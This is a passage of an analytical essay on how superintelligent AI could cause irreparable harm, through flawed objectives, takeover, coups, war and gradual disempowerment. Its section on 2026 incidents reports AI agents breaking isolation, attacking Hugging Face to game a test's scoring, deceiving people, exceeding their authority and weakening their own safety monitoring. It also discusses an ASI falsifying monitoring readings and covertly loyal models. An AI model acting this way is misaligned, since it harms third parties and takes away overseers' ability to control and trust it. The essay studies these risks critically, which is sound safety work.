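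The paper tries to prove that this difficulty is fundamental. In its model, the designer has true preferences about outcomes but can give the agent only an approximate objective, fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The objective is "consequentialist", meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. The agent then finds the plan that scores best. The main theorem sets a minimum for the information about the true preferences that the objective must contain if the results are to be safe on average:

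information needed ≥ (1/a) × D.

D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The quantity a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome where this average is highest. This quantity matters because the designer does not know in advance which safe outcomes will be achievable, and so has to describe many alternatives.

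In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, and the designer will settle for safety half the time. Then D is about 9 bits and the objective needs at least 9 million bits, or roughly one megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues think real cases need far more information. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes.

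The least convincing assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences have patterns. A person who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday, and a short instruction such as "do not kill anyone" rules out a vast number of outcomes. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. The paper argues that generalisation is unlikely to overcome the problem, though models trained on human language appear to generalise about human preferences much more widely than the theorem allows.

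The model also assumes that the agent understands its environment and optimises perfectly, and that nobody updates its objective. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions. They prove that an agent under limited pressure to optimise can do better than no agent, even with an imperfect objective, and they recommend research on machines that keep learning what people want. They leave open how far the danger applies to the usual practice today, in which developers finish training a model and then run it with fixed parameters. Such a model is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, although it might behave as if it were. The result is best read as a reason not to build a very powerful machine that maximises a fixed score.

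### Wrongly learned goals

A machine can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a simple video game. The agent received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. It learned to run and jump past obstacles to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

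The researchers rewarded the agent for exactly what they wanted it to do. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" produced the same behaviour throughout training, so they could not tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. The agent could still avoid pits while pursuing the wrong goal, which makes this kind of failure more worrying than ordinary incompetence.

A language model's goal could be similarly ambiguous. "Do what is good for people" and "do what people approve of" lead to the same behaviour whenever the people scoring the model can tell good work from bad. The two goals diverge when a machine does work that nobody can check, as an ASI often would. More careful scoring would not remove this ambiguity unless developers could also create training cases in which the goals conflict and recognise the right answer.

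### Human values learned from human writing

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a more hopeful account in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), where they argued that human values are easy for a model to learn because they appear throughout its training data. Language models first learn to predict human writing, which is full of praise, blame, promises and regrets. On this view, a model understands what people care about before it is capable of anything dangerous, and later training only has to strengthen what it has already learned.

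Dung discusses a deeper reason for optimism, given by the philosopher Peter Railton. Learning to respond to moral features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to understand the world in general. If so, a system that became highly intelligent would normally also acquire moral abilities, and removing them would damage its other abilities.

This seems right about knowledge. Language models can already discuss ethical problems in detail, and they usually interpret requests sensibly. In 2012, Bostrom suggested that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence devoted to calculating the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That now looks doubtful, at least for machines that begin as language models. But Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation applies here too. A model can describe a good person without being disposed to act like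 one, and the text it learned from also includes a great deal about fraud and conquest.

After training a model on human writing, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The more of it a model undergoes, the more its behaviour may come to reflect the scoring rather than the writing. Dung thinks that reinforcement learning gives some reason to expect goals and abilities to be independent, since developers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward. He leaves open whether this holds for the very broad abilities of a superintelligence. The optimists have a good case that a machine trained on human writing would be less alien than the paperclip maker, but they have less evidence that it would still resemble us after long training on difficult tasks.

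### What AI agents did in 2026

Some evidence on that question comes from July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these tests did not take part. An internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent carried out most of the attack.

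The agents' apparent motive was to get a passing score. Many had been given impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, expected an automatic check to disqualify them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to mislead the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026).

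This is close to what the theory of reward hacking predicts, because the agents pursued the score that the developers had meant as a measure of skill. It also resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents with different tasks sought the same information and access. Self-preservation was less evident, since some agents helped the others at the risk of ruining their own attempts. That fits Bostrom's remark that software agents, which are easy to copy, may have more reason to preserve their goals than themselves.

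The incident also counts against the view that moral understanding is enough. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help their fellow agents. Any human values these models had absorbed did not prevent this, though helping one's peers is also a human value.

Agents have also misbehaved in other cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written before the break-in, covers agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two more, in which agents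 treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Developers catch some problems before release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) mentions increased deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This supports LeCun's expectation that engineers will find and correct faults while machines are still fairly weak. It also shows that a leading company with strong commercial reasons to avoid such faults can still train a model it does not trust enough to release.

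None of these agents is known to have wanted power for its own sake or to have planned beyond its task. The *Progress Report* reported no known case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The July break-in does not clearly change that, since the agents used their access to look for help with a test. Published cases are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because they leave out runs in which nothing went wrong and any misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

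The behaviour of these agents is therefore far from that of an ASI that would sacrifice humanity for its goals, but it shows that current training can produce capable systems that knowingly break rules to get a result. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Better training might remove the tendency before anyone builds an ASI, or it might only teach models to avoid the violations that developers can detect. Developers cannot easily find out which will happen by testing weaker models, because none of those models has been in a position to overpower its testers.

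## What makes a harm irreparable

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody could undo the harm, which has to mean that no later human action could undo the damage to society. Every murder is irreparable in the sense that nobody can bring back the dead, but societies have recovered from terrible losses.

### Existential catastrophe

Irreparable harm on a global scale is usually called an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classified risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. He called a harm "endurable" if people can recover from it or cope with its effects. A "terminal" harm kills its victims or leaves them permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to. An existential risk is terminal for everyone, rather than for one people as genocide is, because it would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life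 or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Under this definition, a harm's duration can matter more than its cruelty. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, though he adds that endurable doesn't mean acceptable. In 2013 he reworded the definition to refer to the potential for "desirable" development, which makes explicit that someone has to judge which futures are good.

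In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the idea as getting locked into a bad future, such as a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him saying that he doesn't mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. So the extinction of *Homo sapiens* might not be a catastrophe in Ord's sense if its descendants carried on what people value.

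It is harder to say when a loss is permanent. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1% chance of ever falling, and it falls after two hundred years. Historians would say that humanity recovered, even though almost everything seemed lost on the dictatorship's first day. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether a definition should judge events before or after the fact, and whether it should refer to the loss of potential or of expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). People deciding whether to build an ASI can only judge beforehand, and for their purposes a harm with a 1% chance of recovery is bad enough to count as irreparable.

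### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. Extinction means no living humans remain. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they can never restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and prosperous.

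Extinction is the hardest of these to bring about. People live in different places, and some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others. A failure of the electricity grid could stop communications, then transport, then food deliveries to cities, and kill an enormous number of people without reaching every farming village. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors.

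Anyone who predicts an irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover by a particular date is not evidence of permanence, so even centuries of poverty would not prove that recovery was impossible. Two disasters with the same death toll could have very different results if only one destroyed the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild.

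People could be permanently disempowered without a disaster, so the survival of scattered villages doesn't rule it out. But automation alone isn't enough to establish permanent disempowerment, because people often delegate decisions and usually keep the ability to take them back.

### What repair requires

People can repair a harm only if they are alive, know that something is wrong, and have the power to change it. An ASI could remove any of these conditions.

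A machine with a reason to get rid of people could search for survivors, unlike an asteroid or a virus. A machine could also kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In Bostrom's 2002 example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device. This would kill even people in the most remote places, but the example assumes that the machine already has vast industrial power and that nobody has managed to stop it.

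People can also survive without understanding their situation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the *Titan* submersible in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted the hull with strain sensors. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency, and the submersible made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

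OceanGate misread accurate instruments, but an ASI might falsify the readings, which would be easier if it also ran the monitoring systems and wrote the news. The persuasion experiments found that people are bad at spotting an AI's false claims, though deceiving every government for years would be much harder than deceiving one person for ten minutes. But an ASI might not need to deceive a population, because people who grow up under an arrangement often regard it as normal.

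A harm can be irreparable even when people know that something has gone wrong, if they have no means of correcting it. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) describes the Viking 1 lander, which NASA had designed to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on Mars, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at its relay. The engineers knew that something was wrong, but the lander could no longer receive an update to fix it.

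A society corrects its mistakes through elections, courts, protests and, as a last resort, force. Tyrants have rarely been able to block all of these for long. They grow old, fight over the succession, lose wars, and depend on soldiers who may refuse to shoot. An ASI could remove these weaknesses. Software doesn't age, and its copies can all have the same goal. Machines could replace the soldiers, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

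The same advantages could entrench human rulers if the machine obeyed them. Moore (2016), summarising Bostrom's categories, describes a small group that controls the first superintelligent computer and uses it to rule the world forever. Aligning the machine only in the narrow sense of making it obedient would not prevent this and might make it easier.

If an ASI were stronger than everyone else combined, it seems more likely than not that its subjects could do little except wait for it to fail. Its rule might not last "perpetually", which is a very strong word for a kind of government that nobody has ever seen. Hardware fails, copies can acquire errors, and human rulers might quarrel over who commands the machine. But the ruler would be working to prevent such failures, with far better tools than its subjects had for causing them.

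### Three test cases

Suppose AI causes a disaster that kills half of humanity but leaves the rest free to rebuild. About four billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 1974. If they kept enough knowledge and farmland, they could probably restore an industrial civilisation within a few generations. This would be the deadliest event in history, but not an existential catastrophe. Whole peoples and languages might still disappear, which Bostrom would call a terminal harm on a local scale. Irreparability is therefore a poor measure of how bad a harm is, and a policy aimed only at preventing irreparable harms would neglect other appalling ones.

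A benevolent machine government might cure diseases, keep the peace and listen to complaints, yet be impossible to remove. Such a government would be irreversible, so the dispute is over whether it is a harm. It doesn't seem to fit Ord's description of a terrible world with little or no value. Sienicki and Sienicki could count it as disempowerment, because in their view prosperity does not make up for a permanent loss of influence. They acknowledge that this depends on a value judgement about which forms of influence matter, and that the loss must be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential.

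Some of the disagreement is about why self-government matters. If it matters only because it tends to produce good decisions, a ruler that reliably made better ones would be an improvement. But if self-government is itself part of a good life, people would lose something important even under an excellent ruler.

A more practical worry doesn't depend on that question. A government designed in 1800 by well-meaning, educated people might have kept women from voting for ever. People today presumably make moral mistakes too, and a government that nobody can remove might preserve those mistakes. A sufficiently wise machine would correct them, but nobody could be sure it was wise before giving it power. Greaves's question about timing applies here. If the government did rule well for ever, people looking back would find no catastrophe, but the people deciding whether to install it would be taking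 a gamble they could never reverse. That seems a good enough reason not to install it.

The remaining case is a comfortable population with no say over its future. Nothing guarantees that whoever is in charge means well. People might be comfortable only because keeping them that way takes few resources, and they could do nothing if that changed. They would be like chimpanzees today, which survive because humans allow it. One test of whether their loss is reparable is whether they could live differently if most of them decided to. If they could, but only with great hardship, they would be dependent but not yet disempowered. If they couldn't, they would have permanently lost control over their future, even if nobody ever mistreated them. A society could gradually reach this condition without any machine seizing power.

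### The argument that there is only one attempt

Engineers usually make technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. Bostrom argued in 2002 that this cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be in a position to learn from the failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same argument about AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

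Yudkowsky's 2026 essay gives the fullest version of the argument. He says that at some point there will be enough machine intelligence in the world to kill everyone if it turned against people. If a plan for surviving that moment fails, nobody can try another, so the plan has to come from experiments on weaker systems, where failure doesn't kill everyone. But a weak system that reasons correctly will predict that it would lose if it turned against people, so its good behaviour may not continue once it could win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

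He doesn't claim that researchers learn nothing from the earlier experiments. His example is the spacecraft Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had flown previous missions and knew the relevant physics extremely well. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, accumulated during eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Researchers understand the inner workings of language models far less well than NASA understood the spacecraft's fuel lines.

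*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but get no second chance with existential risk. He compares permanent safety to writing the most complex software ever made with no bugs and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. On this view, people would have to survive the first ASI and all its successors.

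A simple calculation shows what that would require. If generation n of AI has a chance pₙ of causing an irreparable disaster, and the chances are independent, then

chance of no disaster = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

With a constant 1% risk of disaster per generation, the chance of getting through a hundred generations is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each generation, the chance of never having a disaster is about 98%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that disaster is still certain eventually if the risk shrinks too slowly, for example in proportion to 1/n for the nth generation. Yampolskiy is therefore right that a constant risk, however small, is intolerable over a long enough period. But software need not be perfect to avoid that outcome if the risk falls quickly enough, and most bugs would not be fatal anyway.

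### Danger that grows by degrees

In another interview that Koçak and colleagues analyse, LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with people developing countermeasures along the way. He also thinks that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that many good AI systems could contain a bad one. If he is right, society would probably survive the first serious failure, because the failing system would not be stronger than everything else in the world.

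Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* quote several researchers who make a related objection to it. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks argues that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are competent at it, which would give developers a chance to catch and study the behaviour. Joe Carlsmith notes that people still learn from failures that are not existential. These points are consistent with the claim that one attempt will be critical. The dispute is over how much the earlier lessons would still apply by then.

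Gradual progress helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows. Yudkowsky points out that German troops crossed the Ardennes in 1940 one battalion after another, and France still had no time to build new fortifications there. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important increases in AI capability with the time people need to assess each increase and respond adequately. If the first is shorter, people risk falling behind. They can still be safe if existing restrictions cover the new behaviour, or if they delay the new system until they are ready. LeCun's account would therefore be much more plausible in a slow takeoff, and it could fail in a hard takeoff even if every step were continuous.

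Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that good AI systems would keep a bad one in check. He argues that superintelligences could bargain to divide the gains among themselves and leave nothing for people. This assumes that none of them is aligned. One reliably aligned system might object to the bargain, but if developers built all the systems by similar methods, they could all share the same flaw.

Commenters also ask whether a machine's first attempt to take over would be its only one. A machine has no more experience of conquering the world than people have of stopping it, so it might well fail. Both sides in a war may get only one chance, and one of them often wins. But if people lost, they would have no further chances, and even after a victory they might build another such machine. One commenter doubts that a failed takeover would lead to lasting preventive measures.

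According to Koçak and colleagues, who used language models to compare arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, about two thirds of the basic disagreements over existential risk concern causes and forecasts, and about 11% concern values. More evidence ought to help with disagreements about causes and forecasts, but nobody can safely test whether people could recover from a hostile ASI. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's thesis unproven partly because it leaves open what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

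### What a smaller failure could teach

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that smaller disasters will be much help. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive, so any warning would come from a much weaker system. People might then learn the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that the world urgently needed a more powerful AI for defence. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a divided public could dismiss a warning before it had any effect.

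NASA learned from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Its engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. They understood the spacecraft well enough to change its design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI companies, which they say mostly retrain a model until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

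This suggests that researchers can learn about a much stronger system from a failure only if they identify the failure's cause and have reason to think it would also operate in the stronger system. Investigators only partly identified the cause of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. They learned a good deal about the agents' motives, but not how training had produced them. If a change stopped agents from attacking websites but left those motives in place, researchers would learn little from it about a system that had better ways to act on them.

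Researchers could test their explanation by using it to predict how the next, more capable model will behave before anyone trains it. If its predictions were correct for several generations of models, it would deserve some trust about the next one. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose something similar for AI progress in general, with experts mapping causes and effects to choose early warning signs in advance. This would also make the signs harder to explain away.

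Researchers learn more when a model behaves badly during a test, whatever its reasons, than when it behaves well, because a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Yudkowsky and Soares expect recognition to become more common as models improve. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about an ASI's safety unless researchers could also examine how the model reached its decisions.

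## Irreparable harm without a machine seizing power

ASI could lead to irreparable harm even if no machine turned against people. Its owners could use it to overthrow a government, and a state that feared a rival's machine might start a war before it was finished. People could also lose control of their societies unintentionally, through decisions that each seemed sensible at the time.

### Coups with few accomplices

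A coup can fail because soldiers or officials refuse their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power and failed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the people who might refuse.

The process could begin without anyone planning it. An army might buy autonomous weapons because its rivals have them, and a ministry might automate its paperwork to save money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that rulers would like AI officials because, if properly controlled, they would not take bribes or build power bases of their own. Once machines do enough of this work, whoever controls their instructions needs far fewer human accomplices to abuse power.

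A president might use AI to seize power by insisting that the army's AI systems obey the president rather than the law. An executive at an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal to them. If that model then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and an army could buy one of them without knowing where its loyalty lay. Davidson and colleagues also consider a small group that keeps the most capable systems to itself and uses them to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

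A ruler who took power this way would be unusually hard to remove. Governments today depend on human security forces, so they cannot treat those forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly. Machines would have no family ties to protesters, and with enough surveillance they could find the organisers of a protest before it started. Foreign powers could still intervene, unless the plotters controlled so much of the world that no outsider could help.

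Automation could also make coups harder. Human soldiers sometimes follow illegal orders, but developers might train military AI to refuse them every time. A legislature could also require several institutions to approve any change to the AI's instructions. This is a good objection, but it depends on whether those institutions can check what the systems will do. Developers mostly cannot tell what a model has learned by examining it, so inspectors might miss a secret loyalty. A president could also demand direct control during an emergency, when few legislators would want to object.

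The plotters would also be taking a risk, because they would have to trust the AI while they had few people to keep it in check. If it had hidden goals of its own, their coup might put the AI in power.

### War over a rival's lead

States might fight over ASI before it exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would stand by while a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. The rival might use an ASI to disarm everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances.

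A state that feared a rival's AI development might interfere with the rival's training runs, then launch cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If the rival retaliated and both had nuclear weapons, the conflict could become catastrophic.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn this danger into deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would know that a bid for dominance would invite sabotage, so it would hold back. States would make the threats more predictable by discussing which actions would provoke which responses, letting rivals see into their data centres, and building the centres far from cities. Above all, the three want to deter fully autonomous AI research, because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

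Critics doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks nuclear deterrence worked in the Cold War because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage would not stop improvements in algorithms and chips. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes.

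States would also have trouble judging how close a rival was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The analysts could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, because it might need no new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones.

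High stakes make such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose leaders believe that an attack would certainly stop a rival's project but would also start a war, and that the rival's dominance would be ten times as bad as the war. By that reasoning, they should attack whenever they put the chance of dominance above 10%. Even if their estimates were accurate, about nine in ten attacks just above that threshold would hit a project that would not have led to dominance.

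Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to build ASI and would exist without MAIM. They also say that most projections put months or years between the start of fully automated research and ASI, which would give rivals time to respond. They are probably right that rivals would fear each other's lead anyway. But announcing the threat may not help, since it would give each side another reason to hide its work and to suspect that the other was about to attack.

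*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on how much a state would have to fear from a rival's lead in AI. James Fearon doubts that advanced AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could not rehearse the strike and would face decoys and systems disconnected from outside networks. If he is right, a nuclear power could survive a rival's lead without attacking anyone. But Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were impossible.

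Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment will force a state to choose between war and defeat. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they make their own systems harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. An advantage of this approach is that no one has to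 know exactly when a rival is about to succeed.

A war over ASI could cause irreparable harm if the winner went on to build an ASI and used it to rule permanently. The destruction from the war itself might be repairable, since companies can rebuild data centres and even a nuclear war might leave enough people to restore civilisation.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control through gradual disempowerment, in which human influence shrinks as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any person or machine planning to take over.

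The central claim of "Gradual Disempowerment" is that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they cannot function without them. The US economy, for example, depends on people as both workers and buyers. About 60% of its output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output.

A company that replaced its staff with cheaper AI could undercut its competitors, who would then have to do the same. People would see this coming and stop training for jobs that might disappear, which would make employers rely on AI even more. Kulveit and colleagues present one model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Consumers would then have less to spend, and businesses would increasingly serve other businesses run by AI.

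Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. People live well on investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture also depends on people. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear when those communities lost to others, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas without human followers. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. With a little prompting, even models from other companies would adopt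 the character.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would resemble a "rentier state", which gets its money from oil or a similar source and can more easily ignore its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not correct each other. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence politicians and public opinion. Reversing the process would be difficult because people would lose their means of resistance along the way, including strikes, which achieve little if the employer doesn't need the workers.

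However, the people who own companies and machines could tell an AI manager to keep serving human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee it closely. Their argument is less convincing if the AI is well aligned, because owners could ask it to explain its work and leave the important decisions to them. But most people would have little of that control because they own very little.

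Voters might protect a larger share of the population. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies compete for their support. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. Neither example is a close match, since Norway still needs its workers and pensioners have relatives who work and vote. They suggest that political rights can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them, but no country has yet reached the point where the state needs hardly anyone.

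Law could also relieve the pressure on companies by imposing the same limits on all of them, as many countries did with child labour. The pressure on countries is harder to relieve, because a state that kept people in charge of its economy and army might fall behind one that did not, and no world government exists to hold both to the same rule.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so their account treats people as onlookers. Disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, such as the Luddites', English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may be better placed to organise, and American screenwriters have already used strikes and collective bargaining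 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects outcomes to differ between countries, since the European Union's employment protections and social security might absorb shocks that would cause serious conflict elsewhere.

This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human power look unlikely. It does not rule out a bad outcome, since the Luddites failed to stop the machines and Jedlička himself warns of major social conflict. Resistance has the best chance while economies and armies still need people, but many people may then be enjoying the benefits of AI and see little reason to resist.

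### Many smaller harms

AI could also cause many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some further event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the accumulative hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups it with gradual disempowerment, but the outcomes are quite different. Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear that institutions will keep working without human control, whereas Kasirzadeh fears that they will stop working.

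She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Criminals can attack power grids and communications through poorly protected household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

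A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows how slow weakening could have sudden effects. Suppose that each failure causes m further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an average total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

failures, provided m is below 1. The total is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9, and 100 when m is 0.99. If m reaches 1, the average has no limit in the model. A society could therefore become steadily more fragile for years and notice little change until it was close to disaster.

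But after a large blackout, engineers look for the cause and strengthen the grid, which lowers m. Jedlička also criticises Kasirzadeh for leaving out feedback that would hold the danger back. Her scenario works only if AI creates weaknesses faster than people fix them, which is possible. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and he wants countries to make resilience a core part of their AI strategies.

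Kasirzadeh's argument explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but it is less clear why the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from much of that disruption. A permanent collapse would need a further cause, such as a war that destroyed the means of rebuilding.

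Kasirzadeh also addresses the complaint that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She thinks its complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring to detect when society is nearing a critical threshold. Researchers would have to specify the thresholds in advance, because otherwise almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm the hypothesis.

### Deliberate mass killing

Some people might use AI to kill as many others as they could. The need for expertise has helped limit such attacks, and a capable AI could supply some of the expertise that attackers lack. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers wider access to weapons of mass destruction a greater danger from AGI than war between great powers. The danger would grow if AI found the kind of cheap recipe for destruction that Nielsen fears.

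Attackers would still need materials, practical skill and secrecy, and defenders could use AI too. Misuse is a stronger reason to expect terrible harm than irreparable harm, because survivors could probably rebuild unless an attack reached nearly everyone.

### Which pathways need superintelligence

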